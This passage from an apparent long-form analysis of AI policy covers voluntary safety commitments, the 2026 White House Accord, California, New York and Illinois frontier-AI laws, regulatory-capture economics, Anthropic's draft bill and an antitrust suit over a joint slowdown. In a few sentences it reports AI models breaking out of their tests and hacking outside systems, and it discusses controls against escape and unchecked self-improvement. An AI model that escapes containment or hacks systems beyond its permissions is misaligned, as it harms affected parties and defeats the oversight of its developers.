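A zero means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence, but a company may have acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details from thieves, so the low score on model weights is weak evidence of how well the companies protected them. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the second-lowest score, 34%, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, even though a company that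 wants people to look for flaws has to tell them about the reward.

High scores are also ambiguous, because the study did not measure what companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was closer to the commitments from the start. As in the example, the companies may have claimed credit for what they were already providing.

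The government imposed a binding rule despite the commitments. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place, although the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

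### From Seoul to the Accord

The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check. Companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published one.

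In the earlier formula, the chance of detection was close to 1 and the penalty close to zero. No government fined the eight companies that published nothing, and the Seoul text gave no government the power to do so. The penalty for a vaguer breach was mostly embarrassment. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety information some weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

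Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. It does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

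The Accord's timing fits the model's prediction. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, including models that had broken out of their tests. Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have been enough in that case, which is a good argument for the Accord's other two layers of checking.

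In the model, firms offer self-regulation to a public that wants a law. Here the government also wanted to avoid a law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration that dislikes regulation can use a pledge to answer public alarm, just as the companies can. Participants disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

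The Accord at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. A company can meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract with an auditor, because, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

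Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole in the Accord. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair because the companies hire their own auditors, as vendors do for the certificates they show customers.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, target the companies that can carry them out, and let the public verify the results. The Accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two, especially now that it has dates. It does little to allow public verification, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The public will be able to confirm that a company has an auditor well before it can see the findings, if it ever can.

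### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also hold off a law by arguing that nobody knows enough to write a good one. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that AI safety methods serve this purpose, among others. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. For example, a company avoids privacy law if it trains on data generated by another model and argues that the data describe no real person. It changes the law when it persuades legislators to leave an area to the industry.

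Yew and Judge compare the second strategy to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire runs out of fuel. As they describe it, developers first publish safety frameworks and present the tests behind them as rigorous, so the promises look reliable. The developers also call the science of testing "nascent", which gives governments a reason to support research and delay strict rules. Companies help pay for this research, which makes the voluntary promises look even more scientific. The meat industry did something similar when it paid for studies of what proposed federal rules on chicken farming would cost.

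OpenAI used the argument in 2023, when it urged the government to focus on improving tests. Amodei used it in 2024 against parts of a California bill, writing that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

These examples show that companies make the argument, but not that any law failed because of it. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and their case does not depend on anyone's motives.

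The two statements about testing can also both be true. A test that wrongly flags one safe model in five may sensibly prompt a developer to check a model again, but it would be a bad basis for a fine. It also gives the public little reason to relax. A company is inconsistent if it asks people to trust its framework because the tests are good while asking legislators to wait because the tests are not good.

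Voluntary frameworks have not held off law altogether. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, California's legislature passed the bill Amodei had written about. Later state laws, including California's SB 53, required large developers to publish frameworks like those they had promised in Seoul. Companies had already shown that the requirement was practicable by writing frameworks voluntarily, which made it harder to argue against. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* says the purpose of voluntary rules is to become binding law, and warns that leaving them in place indefinitely leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

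The argument is more convincing about what the laws contain. A law that tells a company to follow its own framework lets the company write much of its own obligation. Cofone (2026) argues more broadly in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards used to measure their own systems. In the earlier example, the firms would accept the law the public wants but persuade the legislature to require four units instead of ten.

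### What companies asked legislators for

Signing a pledge is weak evidence of how a company will react to a bill with similar duties. Lobbying is better evidence, because a company that succeeds has to operate under whatever rules result.

The first important test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of most penalties that applied before any harm had occurred, and got many of them. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had published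 no safety framework at the time, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

Opposing SB 1047 does not show that a company was pretending to care about safety. Many academics disliked the bill, and the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Yew and Judge count that request as an attempt to use open source's good reputation to get an exemption, but independent researchers who rely on these models also wanted the models protected.

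OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models, a much stricter measure. But in March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI bills. This is almost exactly the bargain in the model, with voluntary units offered in return for no law. Two months later, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the dangers of regulation, as many people in Washington had. He had also made his earlier request when no legislature was close to passing such a law, so it committed OpenAI to very little.

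To escape state laws, firms need federal pre-emption, a national law that displaces them. Pre-emption removes laws by legal force rather than forestalling them, but it also affects how much self-regulation firms need to offer. If campaigners have to win over Congress instead of a friendly state, the cost of the campaign in the example might rise from 60 to 90. Firms could then prevent it with one unit of self-regulation instead of four.

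Companies can have honest reasons to want pre-emption. Fifty different laws would be expensive to follow, particularly for small companies, and a model released in one state is available in all of them. The effect of pre-emption depends largely on what replaces the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, without a national safety standard to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban and proposed a federal transparency requirement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

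| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | SB 1047 in August 2024 | State laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Opposed | Asked for relief in return for voluntary cooperation |
| Anthropic | 80% | Thought benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| Google | 77% | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| Meta | 67% | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |

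The first three companies scored within seven points of each other on their voluntary commitments but took different sides on binding law, so a legislator could not have predicted their lobbying from how well they documented their promises. This also counts against a simple version of the backburning theory, in which the companies that invest most in voluntary safeguards resist law the hardest.

After Congress refused to override state AI laws, President Trump tried to curb them himself. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so it also called for a bill that would. The administration followed with a proposal in 2026, which had not become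 law by July. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the proposal as displacing state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

### Money on both sides

Political donations instead reduce the chance that a campaign succeeds. If donations to sympathetic candidates lower that chance from 100% to 70%, the firms in the example need to provide only about one and a half units instead of four. Donating therefore saves a company money if the donations cost less than the safety measures they replace.

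The largest fund on the industry's side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and raised about $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. It campaigns for a single national framework and against what it regards as a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's frontier AI safety bill. Meta set up its own groups to support candidates in state elections, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million. That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes pre-empting state laws without strong federal rules.

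These sums are better evidence of what the donors want than any pledge, because nobody gets the money back, but they don't show why the donors want it. Anthropic's donation annoyed officials who were already hostile to the company, which makes it a more credible sign of conviction, but a safety law can also help a developer by costing its rivals more. Opponents of state laws may sincerely believe that those laws would slow useful research without improving safety. The Brockmans' donation came from their own money, not OpenAI's.

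Brockman signed the Accord for OpenAI a year after the fund started. Promising to regulate oneself while paying to defeat state regulation fits the forestalling model, but it fits equally well with a belief that good practice should stay flexible. The companies' reaction to a bill that made the Accord's four layers compulsory would help distinguish these two explanations. A company that means to hire a serious auditor anyway would pay little more under such a law, and would know that its rivals had to hire one too. It might still worry about fines for honest mistakes or about rules that go out of date. A company that opposed the bill even after legislators had dealt with those worries would be harder to believe.

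## Support for regulation as a way to raise rivals' costs

A company that supports a safety bill may not be sincere either. If the bill would raise its competitors' costs more than its own, the company can gain more from the law than it spends on complying.

In their 1983 paper "Raising Rivals' Costs", the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain by making its rivals' costs go up. They pointed out that this can be easier than predatory pricing, which economists had mostly worried about until then. In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss until its rivals close and then charges more. A company that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and the rivals don't have to close, because they will charge more or sell less as soon as their costs rise. The company can gain even if its own costs rise too, as long as the market price rises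 by more.

American coal mining may be an example. The owners of a small mine claimed that large coal companies had agreed with the miners' union to pay high wages and to impose the same wages on the rest of the industry. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1968 that such an agreement could benefit the large companies, because their machines let them use fewer miners per ton of coal.

### When an expensive rule is profitable

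Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established developer sells 100 units and a new safety rule adds 1 to the cost of each. The rule costs its smaller rivals more, so they raise their prices and the market price goes up by 2. If the developer still sells 100 units, it takes in 200 more and spends 100 more, so its profit rises by 100. If the rule exempts the small rivals, they can keep selling at nearly the old price, so the market price rises by only 0.5 and the developer's profit falls by 50.

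| Who has to follow the rule | Developer's extra cost per unit | Rise in market price | Change in developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, and small rivals pay most | 1 | 2 | +100 |
| Large developers only | 1 | 0.5 | −50 |
| Everyone, at the same cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone, but the developer already complies | 0 | 0.8 | +80 |

Higher prices would drive away some customers, so the gains in the table are too large, but a developer may still gain overall. If the developer in the first row used to earn 5 on each unit and now earns 6, it can lose 16 of its 100 sales and still make slightly more than before.

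The last row is probably the most relevant to AI. A developer that already pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage to rivals that do not, and a law that requires them to test removes the disadvantage. The developer profits from the law only because it was already paying for testing that its rivals skipped, so its profit is poor evidence that it was pretending to care about safety.

George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. His argument gives one reason why legislatures might pass rules like the one in the first row. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and gives five companies $20 million each. All five companies will pay lobbyists to support the rule, and hardly any customers will write to oppose it because each loses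 only $1. Stigler's list of what industries want from government includes control over who may enter the market and power over substitute products. In AI, requiring a licence to train models would control entry, and restricting models that anyone can download would limit substitutes.

Companies that want such a rule need a respectable argument for it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how they get one. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close that day. Politicians who supported the laws could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument.

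The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of regulation to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. It also explains why the companies would welcome less competition. The lead at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, about ten more are close behind, and the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023.

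That shows companies have a motive, but not that any of them has acted on it. R Street would rather leave safety to private bodies, and it expects those that approve unsafe models to lose business. The website seals described earlier give reason to doubt this, since the best-known certifier kept its customers for years while approving untrustworthy sites.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, sets two levels of duty. All developers of such models must publish basic facts when releasing them, such as their intended uses, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

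A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must additionally publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, to which Illinois added an audit requirement and stronger whistleblowing rules.

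| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Revenue above which full duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time allowed to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

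The Illinois audit is the most expensive of these duties for a company that would otherwise do the minimum. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither of the other states has a similar requirement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also covers auditors' access and what companies must publish about the results.

Few estimates of what these laws cost have been published, but a high guess would be $10 million a year, enough for ten employees at $500,000 each and a $5 million audit. That is 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. For Anthropic, it would be about 0.015% if every quarter matched its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Relative to revenue, the laws do burden the smaller companies they cover more, as capture theory predicts, but a cost of 2% is unlikely to drive any of them out of the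 market.

The fines hardly change this. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. A large rival that ignored the law would also face little increase in costs, so it would hardly raise its prices.

### Who supported them

A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the supporters, alongside unions and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The analysis notes that some groups may not have had time to react to late amendments. Meta called the law a positive step after the governor signed it.

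OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under European rules. It welcomed New York's law that December, while asking for a national one.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three laws. But in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that New York's bill was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to them. A company trying to burden small rivals would have had little reason to raise Clark's objection.

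### Start-ups and large rivals

Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train one large enough for these laws to cover, because doing so would cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A start-up that did train one would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. In SB 53's findings, legislators gave the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that smaller developers may become dangerous enough to need another law.

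The three laws therefore resemble the second row of the table, where exempt competitors hold the price down and the supporter loses money. Backing them would have been a poor way for Anthropic to hurt start-ups. The company also seems to have wanted the exemption. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that Amodei repeatedly says rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

How much a developer gains from a rule over equally large rivals depends on which of them already comply. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta also had frameworks by the time SB 53 became law, so requiring everyone to publish one gave Anthropic little advantage. Compulsory audits could give it more, because a company that has already given outside evaluators access has less left to pay for.

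A much stricter law could matter more, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict laws protected the biggest companies. They apparently expected the bill to cost them more than it would bring in. The capture theory can still be right about one company with unusually low compliance costs, but it does not explain the industry's behavior.

### Licences

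Accusations of regulatory capture first became widespread in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back small start-ups or open-source projects.

A licence can protect established companies far better than a duty to publish. If a newcomer spends $20 million a month on staff and computing power and has to wait six months for approval, it will have spent $120 million before its first sale. An established company may have to wait just as long for its next model, but it can keep selling its last one. The agency could also refuse the newcomer a licence. OpenAI led the market at the time, so the critics had good reason to be suspicious.

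OpenAI's other lobbying was less consistent with a plan to build such a barrier. Time magazine reported a month after the hearing that the company had urged European officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk, which would have subjected them to strict duties. OpenAI seems to have wanted light rules for the models it was selling and heavier ones for more powerful systems that nobody had yet built. This could be a sensible view of where the danger lies, but it also suited the company's business.

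By May 2025 Altman had come to oppose requiring government approval before a model's release. A barrier to competitors would have been more useful to OpenAI by then, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong free model that January and several American rivals had caught up. His reversal is therefore evidence against the idea that he had wanted licences to keep competitors out. It is also evidence that he had not firmly believed licences were necessary for safety.

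### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state legislation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to hurt start-ups, because it sells to tens of thousands of them.

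The exemption is the better answer, because Anthropic has a reason to protect start-ups that buy its models but none to protect those that might train competing ones. Sacks also complained about the number of state bills. R Street counts more than 1,500 on AI in a year, and SB 53's exemption doesn't help a start-up deal with the others. But most of those bills have nothing to do with frontier models, and Sacks offered little evidence that Anthropic was behind them.

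Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

### Open-weight models

The accusation is more plausible when the rivals are companies that publish their models' weights. Users can run such a model on rented computers for little more than the rental cost, which limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for models of similar quality.

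Some safety rules would cost the makers of these models far more than they cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose a law requires every developer to be able to cut off a user who misuses its model. Anthropic can already do this because it runs Claude on computers it controls or rents, but a company that has published its weights cannot, however much it spends. If the law removed open-weight models from the market and prices rose by 2, a closed developer with 100 sales would gain 200, twice as much as in the first row of the table.

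Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July 2026 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Sacks and other critics again called this regulatory capture. Amodei argued that a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see much the same lack of control as a benefit, because no single company decides who may use them.

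Nobody can recall an open model once it is released. This is why Anthropic would profit from restrictions on open models, and it is also the safety argument for them, since a model that turned out to help people make weapons would remain available. A legislator therefore can't judge whether a restriction is wise from the fact that Anthropic would profit. Its wisdom depends on what a given model can do once somebody has removed its safeguards, and how much this adds to what people could already do.

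The restriction would also hurt people with no stake in either company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for researchers, who can study and modify them more freely than closed models.

OpenAI's interest is more mixed because it has published an open-weight model. Its spokesperson said that it saw open source as a way of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but the company had not explained how the framework would treat such models. OpenAI also warned about distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this and call it theft. Advocates of open models fear that a crackdown on distillation would also restrict models made without it.

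A legislator could find out whether a company is worried about weapons or prices by proposing that evaluators test open-weight models with their safeguards removed and approve the harmless ones. A company worried about weapons should accept this, but one worried about prices would object because even harmless free models compete with its products.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that publishing safety practices was no longer enough and that the government should regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block models that failed.

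In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have let a court halt a model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Its computing threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so it would have covered smaller models, but it kept a revenue test of $500 million.

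The draft was weaker than Amodei's essay had suggested. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also have displaced the three state laws. Hashim considers its provisions on security and on models that escape their developer's control better than FRONTIER's.

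Anthropic's draft was poorly designed for raising rivals' costs, because it would have produced cheap audits, and a company that wanted to burden its competitors would ask for demanding ones. A different self-interested motive explains the draft better. After the June export controls and the Pentagon's blacklisting, Anthropic had good reason to want a court between itself and the Commerce Department. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

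Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. He argues that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Both irreversible accidents and abuse of the power to halt models are real dangers, but Anthropic had recently experienced a sudden shutdown that it considered unjustified, and a company in that position would probably notice the danger of abuse more readily.

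### The November principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published what Amodei himself called an "early outline" of legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
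- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next.
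- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles are much stricter than the October draft. Licensed testers would replace evaluators who certify themselves, and the government could stop a model before anyone outside the company used it. Amodei still wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Criticism of the leak may have prompted the change, or the draft may have lagged behind his views, as Cimino suggested. The principles are also only an outline, so they leave out the kind of detail that made the draft weak.

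Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, had already objected to an earlier version of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. The government would require practices that Anthropic had already adopted or promised, and the slowdown would come while Anthropic was ahead.

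Karpf is right about the first of these, though a company that adopts a practice out of conviction would ask for the same law. Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on how the law works. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival and every developer has to wait 60 days before using a much stronger model for research. Anthropic stays two months ahead if the rival also has to wait when it reaches the same level, but the rival catches up if the wait applies only to the first model at that level.

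Slower progress could also make every large developer more profitable, including those that are behind. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $4 billion a month until a better one replaces it. If models are replaced every four months, the developer makes $6 billion on each, or $1.5 billion a month. If they are replaced every six months, it makes $14 billion on each, or about $2.3 billion a month. No company could raise its profits this way by slowing down on its own, because its customers would leave for a rival's newer model.

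Foreign companies would not have to obey an American law, and they could keep prices down just as exempt start-ups do in the table. Amodei wants to combine the law with stronger controls on selling chips to China, limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and measures against distillation. These restrictions would protect American companies' profits as well as their safety measures. But it is hard to see how he could leave them out, since a national slowdown achieves little if a less careful developer overseas takes the lead.

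### The antitrust suit

Four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

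The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

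Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering any benefits, but weigh the benefits of most others against the harm. Sharing safety test results would probably fall into the second group. A joint pause is riskier, because agreeing to produce less is a classic way to keep prices up. The companies can answer that they never made an agreement, since rivals can publicly favour the same idea without promising each other anything.

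Asking for a law is legally much safer than agreeing with competitors to pause. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1965 coal case that companies may lobby officials together even if they intend to hurt their competitors. The plaintiffs accept this and do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also accept that each company may slow down by itself. So antitrust law can explain why developers hesitate to promise each other a pause, but it doesn't excuse any developer for rushing its own next model.

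Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin. Senator Josh Hawley ruled it out, saying companies could use an exemption to collude. Felstead suggests a more limited change, in which Congress would allow joint pauses only after a specific danger appears, for a fixed time and subject to review. Companies would find it hard to use such a pause just to keep prices up, because they would have to point to the danger first.

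President Trump objected to the slowdown for a different reason. He asked why the companies wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly enforced. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would make it richer. Their predictions differ because Trump was considering the cost of regulation to the companies, while Sacks was considering its effect on their competitors.

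### Telling strategy from conviction

A rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s. It stood to gain from selling substitutes, but the limits still protected the ozone layer. Legislators can therefore judge a bill by its contents. A supporter's motives matter more when legislators rely on its expertise to write the bill or expect its support to last.

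| What to look at | A company seeking an advantage | A company that thinks the rule is needed |
|---|---|---|
| An amendment that removes its advantage | Loses interest in the bill | Still supports it |
| An exemption for rivals that pose little danger | Opposes it | Accepts it |
| Duties it does not already meet | Avoids them | Supports some of them |
| Drafts it did not expect to become public | Serve its interests more than its public statements do | Match its public statements |
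| Its own conduct before the law passes | Waits | Starts to comply |

Anthropic does well on exemptions. It does fairly well on conduct, since it has delayed its next model and begun a 14-day version of the waiting period it wants the law to impose. Its record on new duties is mixed. Axios reports that it backed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties the state could enforce in court, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. But Anthropic had also asked California to weaken SB 1047. The leaked draft is the clearest evidence against Anthropic, although it favoured the company by limiting the government's power and would have placed little burden on its rivals.

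OpenAI's support for licences in 2023 and for the weaker Massachusetts bill in 2026 is consistent with a company preferring rules it finds acceptable at the time. Businesses normally lobby this way, and OpenAI could do so without being hostile to safety or having a plan against its competitors.

Only the first test in the table lets legislators create the evidence themselves. They could exempt open-weight models that pass an evaluation with their safeguards removed, or require the supporter to meet a standard it now fails, and then see whether the supporter still backs the bill.

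## Grants, publications and careers as reasons to use the safety label

Most individual researchers need a grant, a publication or a job, and describing a project as AI safety can now help with all three. Funders, reviewers and employers judge whether a plan looks promising or a paper is sound, but hardly anyone checks later whether the work reduced any risk.

### What funders ask for

In a *Request for Proposals* that closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and those seeking a small grant were then likely to need only a fuller plan and a short video call. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators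 knew. It also warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to the dangers that worried it most, such as AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to *The Alignment Project*, also from the institute, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. But Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered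 up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, with a deadline in May.

Grants this large give researchers a reason to try the safety label. If the Alignment Project's 60 winners shared £27 million, they received £450,000 each on average. Applicants had at most a 7.5% chance of success, so the expected value of a typical application was at most about £34,000 in research money. A scientist with a suitable project already under way could write the first version of an application in days.

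A pretender would have more trouble with the full application, in which shortlisted applicants had to set out a "theory of change", an account of how their work would lead to safer AI, for expert reviewers to examine. This should be harder to write for a project that has little to do with safety, which is roughly Spence's condition. But the institute also gave each shortlisted team four weeks with a sponsor to improve the application, which probably makes the projects better but also helps a weak connection to safety sound strong.

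Many projects are hard to classify even when everyone is honest. One of the 60 grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are developing a training method with more predictable results. They will test whether it can steer training towards safer models, and whether a technical change can make training faster and the models better. Any AI company would welcome the second result. If the method speeds up training without making it easier to steer, the researchers will still have a good paper, and the public will have paid for progress in capabilities.

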